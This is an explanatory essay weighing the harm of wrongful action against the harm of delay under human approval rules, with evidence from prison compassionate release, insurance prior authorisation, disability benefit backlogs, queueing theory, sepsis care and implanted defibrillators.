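# When waiting for human approval causes irreversible harm: comparing the error of acting with the error of waiting

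## What is the argument that waiting for approval also causes irreversible harm?

Many institutions require a person's approval before an official, a doctor or a computer system can act, usually on the grounds that some mistakes cannot be undone. Health insurers review some treatments before they agree to pay, prison authorities review a dying prisoner's request to go home, and European law calls for human oversight of certain automated systems. Critics answer that people also suffer permanent harm while they wait for approval. This dispute is much older than artificial intelligence, and much of the evidence concerns human officials.

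Frederick Bardell's case illustrates the critics' argument. In September 2020, while he was serving a federal sentence in Texas, a scan pointed to colon cancer that had already spread to his liver. The doctor responsible for the prison put the likelihood of cancer at 90 to 95 percent. The next month Bardell asked the Federal Bureau of Prisons to support early release on medical grounds, a request that prisoners must make before they can go to court. The Bureau refused on October 30, saying his records did not show that his health was failing badly enough. Government lawyers relied on that refusal when they opposed his release in court. A judge ordered his release on February 5, 2021, a week after a colonoscopy confirmed stage IV cancer, and Bardell died nine days after leaving prison. In *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Conditions of Confinement* (2026), the Justice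 Department Office of the Inspector General judged the Bureau's handling of the request seriously deficient. Its investigators found that Bardell lacked a firm diagnosis in October only because the prison had failed to arrange the colonoscopy in time.

Bardell might have died of cancer just as soon at home. But if releasing him was right in February, it was very probably right in October, and the hundred days he was held between the refusal and the release could not be undone by a later order.

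### Terms

Under prior approval, an action may not take effect until a person has authorised it. Under retrospective review, someone checks the action after it has taken effect and can reverse it. Under provisional action, someone acts at once, but the action lapses after a limited time or is reversed unless a later check confirms it.

Decision-makers can make two kinds of error under any of these rules. An error of acting is taking an unwarranted action, such as releasing a prisoner who is still dangerous. An error of waiting is taking a warranted action too late or not at all, as happened in Bardell's case. The approval window is the time between when someone could act and when a person decides on the action. Reviewers differ in their catch rate, which is the share of unwarranted actions they stop, and in their wrongful block rate, which is the share of warranted actions they stop by mistake.

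Irreversible harm and non-compensable harm are easy to confuse. A harm is irreversible if no later decision can remove its effects, and non-compensable if no payment or substitute can make up for what the person lost. A death is both. In an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the destruction of a refrigerator is irreversible but compensable, because a new one makes up for the loss. If a customs officer wrongly confiscates a traveller's only photograph of a dead parent, the harm is non-compensable but reversible, because no sum of money would replace the photograph but the officer can return it.

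Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that "irreversible" can describe too much. Every decision is irreversible in a thin sense, because time runs one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. If losses like that counted, every delay would cause irreversible harm, and critics of approval rules would not need to argue their case. Sunstein answers that permanence makes a serious loss worse but doesn't make a trivial one serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody thinks it calls for special precautions. The critics therefore need cases in which waiting causes a loss that is both serious and permanent.

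### The case for prior approval

Set out step by step, the case for prior approval is this:

1. Some actions, when they are mistaken, cause harm that is irreversible and non-compensable.
2. Retrospective review comes too late to help the people who suffer that harm.
3. A person who examines such actions beforehand will stop some of the mistaken ones.
4. Holding an action back until that person decides does no comparable harm.
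5. So a person should decide before the action takes effect.

Defenders of approval rules often leave premise 4 unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If waiting were as dangerous as acting, the first three premises would give no reason to wait.

In many settings all four premises are true. Sunstein retells a well-known example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 imagined officials deciding whether to open a virgin redwood forest to loggers before they know what the forest is worth or what the timber will bring. Felling is permanent for practical purposes, while a forest left standing this year can still be felled next year. Arrow and Fisher concluded that it is worth paying something to wait for the missing information. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) describes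 the general policy as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. A rule of prior approval applies this policy on a small scale, accepting a delay to keep the choice open.

For automated systems, the argument also depends on timing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), its staff argue that oversight probably matters most while a system is running, when a person can still step in before the system's output takes effect.

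Bardell's story also supports the defenders. He was in prison for distributing child pornography, and under the sentencing guidelines a court should release a sick prisoner only if it finds that he is not a danger to others. A mistake could permanently harm a child. The judge who ordered his release also required the probation office to approve a release plan first. At least nine prison employees did not read the order properly, and they hurried Bardell out without the plan. Another prisoner drove him to the airport and left him at the kerb without a wheelchair. He reached Florida in clothes soiled with blood and excrement. The Bureau had already been too slow to release him for months, but the check its staff skipped might have got him home decently.

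### The reply

Critics of prior approval can grant nearly all of this. Their reply, with the numbering carried on from the case above, is:

6. Some warranted actions prevent irreversible harm only if they happen before a certain moment.
7. An approval rule delays the warranted actions it covers along with the unwarranted ones, and reviewers will stop some of the warranted ones altogether.
8. So some of these actions will come after that moment, or never.
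9. A late approval then does no more for the person harmed than a late reversal does for the victim of a wrongful action.
10. So waiting is not a safe default, and the risk of irreversible harm does not by itself show that a person should decide first.

The argument challenges premise 4, the claim that holding an action back does no comparable harm. A critic can accept that wrongful actions do permanent damage, that review afterwards comes too late for the victims, and that reviewers catch some mistakes, but still deny that things stay the same while approval is pending. A redwood forest changes little in that time, but a tumour keeps growing.

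Sunstein makes the same point about environmental policy, where "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." His main example is climate change, where, unlike with the redwoods, the risk of permanent damage is a reason to act early. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so people who worry about permanent damage want governments to act first and learn later. Yet governments and firms cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, and some economists have argued for going slowly for that reason. Since both acting and waiting can have permanent effects, permanence alone cannot settle which is better. Sunstein thinks the losses from climate change justify the investment, but he reaches that conclusion by comparing how likely and how large the losses are.

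The option-value argument has a second weakness when applied to approvals. Fisher later listed three conditions for the extra value to arise: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. The second condition often doesn't hold in an office. Waiting is worthwhile if somebody learns something in the meantime, but nobody learns anything while a request sits at the bottom of a pile. In Bardell's case, the missing information was a colonoscopy result that the Bureau itself was slow to obtain.

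The reply shows only that someone has to compare the two errors, not that acting first is better. Comparing them takes a method for weighing losses that no money can repair. A defender of approval rules might also hold that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, in which case a loss caused by acting would count for more than an equal loss caused by waiting.

### Three ways an approval rule can do harm

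An approval rule can cause harm in three ways, though critics tend to call all of them "delay." The wait itself can do harm, a reviewer can mistakenly refuse approval, and a shortage of reviewers can leave some cases without any decision.

Waiting for approval does harm when it lasts until the action can no longer work. Kathleen Valentini's doctors wanted a scan, but eviCore, a company that reviews treatment requests for insurers, delayed it. By the time doctors found her cancer, according to physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Hospital, a less radical and possibly more successful treatment was no longer an option. Surgeons amputated her leg, hip and pelvis, and she later died. This account comes from the American Medical Association's *Cancer killed Kathleen Valentini, but prior auth shares the blame*, which draws on a brief that doctors' groups filed on her side of a lawsuit. Even those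 groups accept that no one can ever know how she would have fared without the delay. Almost every individual case of this kind has the same problem, because showing that waiting was an error requires a comparison with something that did not happen.

People can also blame approval for a delay that arose elsewhere. During the flood of July 4, 2025 in Kerr County, Texas, a firefighter asked by radio for an emergency alert telling residents to find higher ground. According to recordings that CBS News reviewed, the dispatcher replied, "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor." But the county sheriff later told state legislators that a sergeant approved the alert one minute after the request, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The alert then took another 40 minutes to go out, while two dispatchers handled everything else that was happening that night. Skipping the approval would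 have sent the alert only one minute sooner.

A mistaken refusal can do as much damage when it is quick as when it is slow. For months the insurer of Eric Tennant, a 58-year-old West Virginian with cancer, refused to pay for a treatment his doctor had recommended, calling it "not medically necessary", according to News From The States' *W.Va. man dies months after his health insurance repeatedly denied cancer treatment*. The treatment would have cost the family $50,000. After journalists contacted the insurer, it reversed its decision, but by then, according to Moneywise, Tennant was too ill to have the treatment. He died in September 2025. Defenders of prior approval argue against relying on retrospective review because it comes after the harm, and the insurer's correction failed Tennant for the same reason.

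Some disputed refusals are less clear. The Marshall Project's *Old, Sick and Dying in Shackles* (2018) describes the case of Kevin Zeich, a federal prisoner who was nearly blind and had cancer. He had three and a half years left to serve, and his doctors expected him to live for less than half of that. His warden approved his request for release, but officials at the Bureau of Prisons rejected it, citing his life expectancy. If the warden and the officials were all competent judges, this was a marginal case, one on which competent decision-makers disagree, so a change of rule would change the outcome. Under the Bureau's rules, the warden, the general counsel and the medical director all consider a medical request before the director will take it to court. Each extra reviewer adds a chance of blocking a good release as well as a bad one.

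When there are too few reviewers, some people never get an answer. During the period covered by The Marshall Project's *31,000 Prisoners Sought Compassionate Release During COVID-19* (2021), the Bureau of Prisons approved 36 of those requests. Of the 256 federal prisoners who died after falling ill in the pandemic, 35 were still waiting for a decision. Over a four-year period before 2018, according to The Atavist Magazine's *The Quality of Mercy*, 81 prisoners died waiting for the Bureau to respond, and 306 went home. We can't tell from these counts how many of the dead had a good case for release, or how many would have lived longer outside. But they show that errors of waiting can happen without any official making a decision. The First Step Act of 2018 partly addressed the problem by letting prisoners go to court themselves 30 days after their request, and judges then released thousands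 during the pandemic.

Bardell's prison had a similar shortage. It held 1,480 people and had no doctor of its own. The regional doctor who had to approve outside appointments visited two or three days a month, yet he ordered Bardell's scan within a day of the abnormal blood test. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General traced the late colonoscopy to understaffing, scarce appointments during the pandemic and poor scheduling. So the approval rule helps explain Bardell's late release but little of the delay in diagnosis.

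EviCore told ProPublica that its insurance reviews cut waste, save money and improve care. Some needless treatments do hurt patients, but much of what an insurer could lose by approving too readily is money, which can be repaid. The Tennant and Valentini cases therefore show that waiting can do permanent harm, but they reveal little about the harder situation in which wrongly acting and wrongly waiting both do permanent harm.

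### Human officials and machines

Child protection is perhaps the clearest example of that harder situation. A social worker can do harm that no later ruling can undo, either by leaving an abused child at home or by taking a child from a safe family. But people make these decisions, and software at most advises them.

The distinction matters because researchers classify automated systems by what the human does. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues describe a human as "in the loop" when they take an active part in the system's decisions, "on the loop" when they supervise and intervene only when necessary, and "out of the loop" when the system runs without direct intervention. Prior approval is a strict version of the first arrangement, because the system cannot act until the human approves, whereas under supervision it acts unless the human intervenes. Chiodo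 and colleagues also list ways in which human involvement fails, including too little time to react, late notification and overload, all problems that an overworked prison doctor would also face.

A tool that is meant only to advise can in effect make the decision. The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who often followed the scores of a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, although the officers had the final say. Even so, figures on children whom the authorities removed or left at home record the choices of social workers and judges. They can show whether both errors do lasting harm, and roughly how much, which is the main question in the dispute over premise 4, but not how often a machine would be wrong if it acted alone.

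## When does a delay become a harm that cannot be undone? The case of late benefit payments

Whether a delay does lasting harm depends on what happens to the person while they wait for approval. Someone whose passport arrives a month late may only be frustrated, but a month's delay in treating a growing tumour may decide whether the patient lives. Some actions are useless after a deadline, some delays do damage that accumulates, and others expose people to a constant risk of a sudden event.

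### Three patterns of harm

A flood warning helps only people who can still reach higher ground, and a rent payment helps a tenant facing eviction only if it arrives before the bailiffs do. In cases like these, delay does harm only if it runs past the deadline, when the action can no longer achieve anything. The harm therefore depends on the share of cases that run past the deadline, which the average delay doesn't show. Suppose one benefits office decides every claim in 30 days, while another decides nine claims out of ten in 10 days and the tenth in 210 days, which also averages 30. If every claimant faces eviction on day 60, the first office decides every claim in time, but the second is too late for one claimant in ten.

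Other delays do damage that accumulates. A claimant with no income borrows money, falls behind on bills and gets out of practice at their job. If every week adds the same amount of damage, the average wait is a good guide to the total harm. But the damage often grows faster as the wait goes on, as when interest builds on a debt, so one person who waits a year suffers more than twelve people who wait a month each combined. Early damage may also be easier to repair. A homeowner can pay off a month's arrears, but usually can't get back a house that the bank has sold.

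A constant risk works differently. While someone waits for approval to replace dangerous wiring, the wiring may get no worse, and most people in that position will come to no harm. A few will have a fire. Let r be the hazard rate, which is the chance of the event per unit of time for someone who has escaped it so far. The probability that the event happens within time t is then:

1 − exp(−rt)

The formula comes from multiplying the chances of having no fire in each part of the wait. If the wait is divided into n equal short intervals, the chance of a fire in each is about rt/n, so the chance of no fire during the whole wait is about (1 − rt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt).

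Suppose the faulty wiring starts fires at a rate of 2 percent a month. Over six months, rt is 0.12 and the chance of a fire is 1 − exp(−0.12), or 11.3 percent. Over a year, the chance is 21.3 percent. When rt is small, the probability is close to rt, so halving the wait roughly halves the risk. Unlike with a deadline, the risk starts immediately.

However, this is the risk during the wait, which is larger than the risk the wait adds. New wiring can catch fire too. If it did so at 0.5 percent a month, the household would face a 3 percent chance of a fire over the same six months even with prompt approval. The delay would add only the difference, about 8 percentage points. Many arguments about people who die while waiting for officials leave out this subtraction.

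Harm that accumulates during a delay can also create a deadline. Eric Tennant's cancer progressed while his insurer refused to pay for treatment, until he was too ill to have it.

### Why waits grow sharply when reviewers are busy

Much of an approval window can pass before a reviewer even opens the file. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is:

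1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A reviewer's capacity is the number of cases they can decide per hour when there is always work to do. Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 10 cases an hour. If 8 cases arrive each hour, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(10 − 8), or half an hour. If 9.5 arrive, it is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two hours. The average case takes four times as long, even though the workload has grown by less than a fifth and the reviewer is working just as fast.

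| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

This happens because cases arrive unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save that time for a rush at eleven. A reviewer with a fifth of the day free soon catches up after a rush, but one with only a twentieth free often faces the next rush before clearing the last.

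The formula assumes that one reviewer takes the cases in order, that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that nobody gives up and leaves, that the queue can grow to any length, and that the office has been running long enough for the average to settle. Arrivals must stay below capacity, because otherwise the backlog keeps growing and there is no stable average.

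Most of these assumptions don't hold in real offices. Several reviewers who share one queue will usually get to a case sooner than a single reviewer who is equally busy. But if arrivals or review times vary unpredictably, waits still rise steeply as the reviewers get close to being busy all the time.

Reviewers who are sometimes idle may therefore still be worth the money. An office that hires just enough people for its average workload will have long waits, but a little spare capacity shortens them considerably. In the example with 9.5 arrivals an hour, raising capacity from 10 cases an hour to 10.5 cuts the mean time from two hours to one. Sending half a case fewer per hour for approval would have nearly the same effect, so a rule that also sends trivial cases for approval can badly delay the serious ones.

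### How long disability claimants wait

Disability benefits in the United States illustrate these patterns. The Social Security Administration runs two programmes: Disability Insurance, for people who have worked and paid into the system, and Supplemental Security Income, for people with very little money. Both generally pay claimants only after an official accepts that they are disabled, although they make some payments before a final decision. People make these decisions, so the figures below are about human delay.

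The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how disability claims are decided and appealed in *Social Security Disability* (2020). An examiner in a state office makes the first decision. Claimants who disagree with it can ask a different examiner to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, then turn to an Appeals Council and finally sue in federal court. Among appeals that finished within the agency between fiscal years 2008 and 2019, 49 percent ended with an award of benefits. Some of these claimants may have won because their health got worse or new medical evidence turned up during the appeal, so the figure doesn't measure how often the first examiner was wrong.

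Applications surged after the 2008 recession, and the queue for a judge lengthened. According to GAO, the median wait for a hearing decision rose from 396 days for people who requested a hearing in fiscal 2011 to 687 days by fiscal 2016. Reconsideration by a second examiner took about 110 to 120 days throughout. The median time from first claim to the end of the appeal rose from 561 days for claims filed in fiscal 2010 to 839 days for those filed in fiscal 2015.

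Hearings have become faster since then, but reconsideration has become slower. The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* gives average times of 226 days for an initial claim, 241 days for a reconsideration and 284 days for a hearing. A claimant who went through all three stages at the average pace would have waited 751 days, plus any time spent preparing the appeals.

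Initial decisions have sped up since fiscal 2025. In *Statement for the Record*, Social Security Commissioner Bisignano (2026) told two House subcommittees that initial claims took 184 days in May 2026, down from 233 two years earlier, and that the agency's budget would support a cut to 140. The Social Security Administration (2026) says examiners now clear 13 percent more cases a week than in fiscal 2025.

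Initial claims got faster while the Social Security Administration was losing staff. Figures the agency sent to Senator Collins show that its full-time permanent staff fell by 15 percent, from 56,645 in fiscal 2024 to 48,430 in April 2026. Bisignano's predecessor had warned Congress about such losses in *Testimony by Martin O'Malley*, comparing the agency to a police department that takes longer to answer emergency calls when it has fewer officers. That comparison holds only if each employee completes the same number of cases as before. It also matters which jobs are lost, because the examiners who make the initial decisions work for the states.

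Faster work at one stage can also lengthen the queue at the next, because examiners who decide claims sooner also refuse people sooner. In fiscal 2025 the agency completed 2.36 million initial claims and received 2.11 million, so the backlog of initial claims shrank. But it received 414,000 requests for hearings and completed only 395,000. Allsup (2026), a company that represents claimants, notes that the agency projects in its budget request that pending hearings will rise from about 281,000 to 349,000 by the end of fiscal 2026.

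Even the backlog of initial claims may be growing again. Bisignano put it at 862,000 in May 2026, but *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports 911,000 in the agency's results for the full fiscal year. That is still 23 percent lower than in fiscal 2024. Over the same two years, the average time for an initial claim fell by 40 days and the average wait for a hearing fell by 72 days.

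Some of the waiting is set by law and would remain even if examiners decided every claim immediately. Disability Insurance payments start only after a five-month waiting period, and most recipients wait another 24 months for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. *Bill Would Cut Wait Times for Social Security Disability, Medicare Payments* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would phase out the five-month wait over five years and abolish the Medicare wait.

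### Dying during the wait and dying because of it

GAO matched the agency's records of appeals against its records of deaths. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2019, 109,725 people died after appealing a refusal and before receiving a final decision. GAO compares this with roughly 9 million appeals, which gives 1.2 percent. Some people appealed more than once, so the share of the 7.9 million individuals involved is higher, at 1.4 percent.

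People also die before they reach an appeal. O'Malley said that about 30,000 people died in fiscal 2023 while waiting for a disability decision (Nextgov/FCW, *30,000 died in fiscal 2023 waiting for disability decisions from Social Security*, 2024). An average of more than 1.6 million people were waiting during that year, so the deaths equaled about 1.9 percent of that number.

These figures fit a constant risk reasonably well, and the agency's actuaries have estimated the rate for one part of the process. *Probability of Death While Pending an Administrative Law Judge Determination* (Goss, Walsh and Kestenbaum, 2018) found that adults waiting for a judge in fiscal 2017 died at a rate of 0.919 percent a year, adjusted for age and sex. The average hearing decision took 605 days that year, so the hazard formula gives a 1.5 percent chance of dying before the decision. At the 266-day average the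 agency reported for October 2025 to April 2026, the chance would be 0.7 percent.

So faster hearings mean that fewer people die while waiting for one, but they may not reduce the total number of deaths. A claimant with a failing heart might die on the same day with or without the benefit, and a quicker decision would only mean that they died as a recipient rather than a claimant.

Simple comparisons of death rates don't show whether waiting for benefits kills people. Goss and colleagues found that adults waiting for a judge died at about 2.7 times the rate of other people of the same age and sex. But workers in their first two years on disability benefits died at 3.56 percent a year, almost four times the rate of those still waiting. This higher rate doesn't mean that benefits cause deaths. Recipients are sicker on average, because examiners tend to approve the most severe cases early and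 only about half of the people waiting for a judge will qualify.

Comparing claimants from different years is more informative. Among people who filed in fiscal 2011 and appealed, the median wait for a final decision was 572 days, and GAO found that 1.04 percent died before getting one. For those who filed in fiscal 2015, the median was 839 days and 1.57 percent died. If we treat the median as everyone's wait, the hazard formula gives a death rate of about 0.67 percent a year for the first group and 0.69 percent for the second. A larger share of the later group died waiting, apparently because they waited longer, as there is little sign that they were dying faster.

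The number of people who died while waiting for a judge rose from 6,931 in fiscal 2006 to 9,570 in fiscal 2017, but the actuaries Goss and colleagues attribute the whole increase to more people being in the queue. The adjusted death rate fell slightly. GAO, however, reports that the annual death rate among people with pending appeals rose from 0.52 percent in fiscal 2011 to 0.72 percent in fiscal 2018. It did not adjust for the claimants' ages, and its data undercount deaths in the early years.

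A steady death rate doesn't prove that the delays were harmless, because prompt payment might have lowered the rate for everyone in the queue, however long they had waited. To find out, researchers would need to compare claimants with similar people who received benefits at once, and neither GAO nor the actuaries made that comparison. GAO also had no information on causes of death.

How many of these deaths the waits caused depends heavily on what one assumes. Suppose half of the 109,725 people had valid claims, in line with the success rate of appeals generally, and prompt payment would have prevented a tenth of the deaths among them. The waits would then have caused about 5,500 deaths over 12 years. Both assumptions are guesses. The people who died may well have been sicker than other claimants, and so more likely to qualify. Prompt payment could have prevented far more than a tenth of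 the deaths, or almost none. The total of 109,725 is therefore a poor measure of how many deaths the waits caused, though it is a good measure of how many people the system failed to answer in time.

GAO found that about 48,000 people, or 1.3 percent of those who appealed, filed for bankruptcy between fiscal 2014 and 2019 while awaiting a final decision. Of these people, 44.6 percent eventually won benefits, so thousands went bankrupt while the government owed them money or soon would. But about 45,000 applicants had filed for bankruptcy before applying for benefits, and another 90,000 did so after a final decision. Lost wages and medical bills can bankrupt people even without a delay, and GAO did not try to estimate how many bankruptcies the delays caused.

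### Does a longer wait make people less likely to work again?

For employment, there is much stronger evidence that the delay itself does damage. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2015) studied what happened to applicants for Disability Insurance in the years after they applied. State offices assign claims to examiners in a way that is close to random, and some examiners are habitually slower than others, so two similar applicants can wait for different lengths of time only because they were assigned different examiners. The study used these differences because a complicated medical history can both slow down a claim and make it harder to work, so simply comparing slow claims with fast ones would reveal little about the effect of delay.

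Examiners also differ in how often they approve claims, and receiving a benefit can itself discourage people from working. The economists therefore estimated the effect of the delay separately from the effect of the award.

They found that an extra 2.1 months of initial processing time reduced the share of applicants who later did substantial work by 0.36 percentage points, or 3.5 percent. Substantial work means earning more than the agency's limit for disability claimants, which was $1,260 a month in 2020 for people who were not blind. Average annual earnings fell by $178, or 5.1 percent. The effects lasted several years and were concentrated among people whose claims succeeded at the first attempt.

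The limit on earnings may explain this. A claimant who takes a job that pays more than the limit puts the claim at risk, so many stay out of work until they get a decision. Meanwhile, their skills fade and they lose touch with employers. This damage builds up during the wait and continues after the decision.

The effect on any one applicant is small, partly because only about a tenth of applicants would have held substantial work anyway. Across a million applicants, though, it means 3,600 fewer people in such work. A long appeal could do much more harm, since applicants who were refused at first spent on average more than 15 further months appealing. If the harm grew in proportion to the delay, 15 months would reduce later employment by about 2.6 percentage points. This is a rough extrapolation, because the measured effect came mainly from people who never had to appeal.

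The method's one weak point is that slow examiners may also treat claimants differently in some other way that affects later work, such as demanding more medical examinations, and the estimate would then include the effect of that treatment. Even so, this evidence is better than the counts of deaths and bankruptcies, because it compares people who waited longer with similar people who did not.

### What back payment can and cannot repair

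When the agency approves a claim late, it can repair part of the harm by paying benefits for many of the months that have passed. A claimant who borrowed from a sister can repay her, and one who spent savings can replace them. If every claimant could borrow cheaply against the eventual award, a late payment would do little damage.

For most claimants, a late benefit payment arrives too late for much of what it was meant to buy. It won't reverse a bankruptcy or an eviction. It doesn't replace lost wages either, because the agency pays the benefit it owed, not what the claimant might have earned in a later job. Nextgov/FCW noted that claimants are often waiting for health insurance as well as income. Someone who went without medicine for a year can receive the cash for that year, but can't go back and get the treatment they missed.

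If the claimant dies, the family can continue the appeal, and the next of kin may receive the back payment. The government has then paid its debt, but not to the person who needed the money. The delay can no longer be reversed or compensated for that person, whether or not it contributed to the death.

As with health insurance, an error of acting here mostly costs money, which the agency can try to recover, so the usual argument for prior approval is weak for disability benefits. A better argument is that paying everyone who applied would be very expensive. The two programmes paid out about $185 billion in fiscal 2019, and about half of the people who pursue an appeal never qualify.

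Paying first and checking later could hurt claimants too. Many would have spent the money by the time an official asked for it back, and some might end up in the same bankruptcy courts. People who already receive a benefit face a similar danger when an agency stops it by mistake. American courts have considered this problem in constitutional cases.

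## What does urgent and routine medical care show about the cost of waiting?

Disability claimants wait for months, and nobody knows how many of those who died would have lived if they had been paid promptly. The evidence from medicine is better because hospitals record when a patient arrives and when treatment begins. For one implanted device, researchers have also randomly assigned patients to longer or shorter waits.

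### Sepsis and the cost of an hour

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. Emergency doctors can give antibiotics for it without asking permission, so approval rules didn't cause the deaths described here. But the figures give a rough idea of the harm an approval rule would do if it delayed treatment this urgent.

In 2013, New York State began requiring its hospitals to follow protocols for sepsis. Within three hours, staff had to take blood samples to look for bacteria, measure lactate (a chemical in the blood that rises in severe illness) and give antibiotics that work against many kinds of bacteria. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals. For half of these patients, staff completed all three steps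 within 1.3 hours. Of all the patients, 22.8 percent died in hospital.

After adjustment for age, other illnesses and how sick patients were on admission, each extra hour was associated with 4 percent higher odds of death. Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so for a patient with a 22.8 percent chance of dying, this increase corresponds to a 23.5 percent chance, or about seven more deaths per thousand patients. Patients whose care took six hours were about 3 percentage points more likely to die than those whose care took less than one hour.

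If the delay itself causes these deaths, waiting an hour for approval would kill about seven in every thousand sepsis patients, while a five-minute phone call would kill fewer than one.

However, Seymour and colleagues didn't assign patients to fast or slow treatment. A hospital that gives antibiotics quickly may also have more nurses, and its patients might do better anyway. Patients with vague symptoms take longer to diagnose and may be harder to treat. Both differences would make speed look more useful than it is.

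Other biases work in the opposite direction. Doctors hurry to treat the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die, and this makes fast treatment look worse. Slow treatment also looks better because patients had to survive ten hours to be counted as treated in the tenth, while anyone who died in the second hour, before staff had completed the three steps, was left out of the comparison.

The researchers calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away their result. It would need to be at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and multiply the odds of death by more than 1.35. Such a factor is possible, but their adjustments for age and illness would have to have missed it.

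Not every delay in sepsis care was linked to more deaths. Patients who got intravenous fluids later were no more likely to die, but the researchers warn that doctors give fluids sooner to sicker patients, which could hide a benefit of giving them early.

Studies of antibiotics also disagree. According to *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival*, a 2006 study found that mortality rose by 7.6 percent for every hour that septic shock, the most severe form of the illness, went untreated. Several later studies found no link between delay and mortality. An earlier pooled analysis of 11 studies found no statistically significant benefit from giving antibiotics within three hours, though its estimate was close to New York's and much less precise.

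*The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* finds that most of the delay in sepsis care is the time doctors take to recognise the condition, rather than the time between their order and the start of treatment. Software that helps doctors notice sepsis could therefore save more time than speeding up the steps after the order.

### A sepsis alert that clinicians had to confirm

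The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), software developed at Johns Hopkins, scans patients' records and alerts staff when someone may have sepsis, but a clinician decides whether to treat.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on the use of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, in five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89 percent of the alerts, and did so within three hours for 73 percent. The system caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, but clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. If TREWS had ordered antibiotics by itself, most of the patients who received them would not have had sepsis, in the clinicians' judgement.

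In 2022, Adams and colleagues studied more than 590,000 encounters. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert no clinician confirmed in that time. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

Faster antibiotics probably explain only part of this difference. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that patients with a prompt response got antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. By the New York estimate, that would lower mortality by only a little over one percentage point. The rest could come from other care that followed the alert, or from differences between the patients. Clinicians are likely to take longer to confirm an alert when the symptoms are confusing or the ward is short of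 staff, and those patients may get worse care in other ways too. Adjusting for severity of illness doesn't remove this problem, because medical records don't show how busy the nurses were.

A randomised trial would avoid most of this bias, but few researchers have run one. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, covered 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened when hospitals used the software. In one of the three, a randomised trial at a hospital in Thailand, 68 percent of sepsis patients in the group with alerts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 percent under usual care. So alerts can speed up treatment, but it is less certain that they save lives. *Transforming sepsis management*, another 2025 review, describes the evidence for better patient outcomes as limited.

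Some alerts save no time because they come after the doctor has acted. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* discusses a widely used model from Epic, which makes hospital records software. The model reportedly identified 87 percent of high-risk patients. But when researchers used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the figure fell to 53 percent. Doctors order that test when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting their suspicion.

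TREWS and Epic's model are both old by AI standards, and their error rates are a poor guide to newer systems. But the problem of comparing prompt clinicians with slow ones doesn't depend on the software, so it will also affect studies of newer alerts.

### A device that acts without approval

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, which surgeons place in people at risk of sudden cardiac death, shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It does this without human approval because nobody could approve the shock in time. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and without treatment the patient loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes.

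*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that the device's response depends mainly on how fast the heart beats and for how long. The device acts when both exceed programmed limits. Many devices first try a short burst of rapid pacing, which can stop some fast rhythms without a shock.

But a fast heartbeat isn't always dangerous. Some fast rhythms start in the upper chambers of the heart and are rarely fatal, and even those from the lower chambers often stop without treatment. Treating a harmless rhythm with a shock is an error of acting that can cause pain and fear, and can set off a dangerous rhythm. The error of waiting is to give a needed shock too late, which can kill the patient.

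For years, doctors mostly worried that implanted defibrillators would wait too long. They believed that the devices had to respond quickly, and at fairly low heart rates, to prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. They knew that this caused more unnecessary shocks but accepted them for the sake of safety.

A trial called MADIT-RIT tested that belief. As *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes, it randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups, whose devices waited for different lengths of time before acting:

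| Group | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
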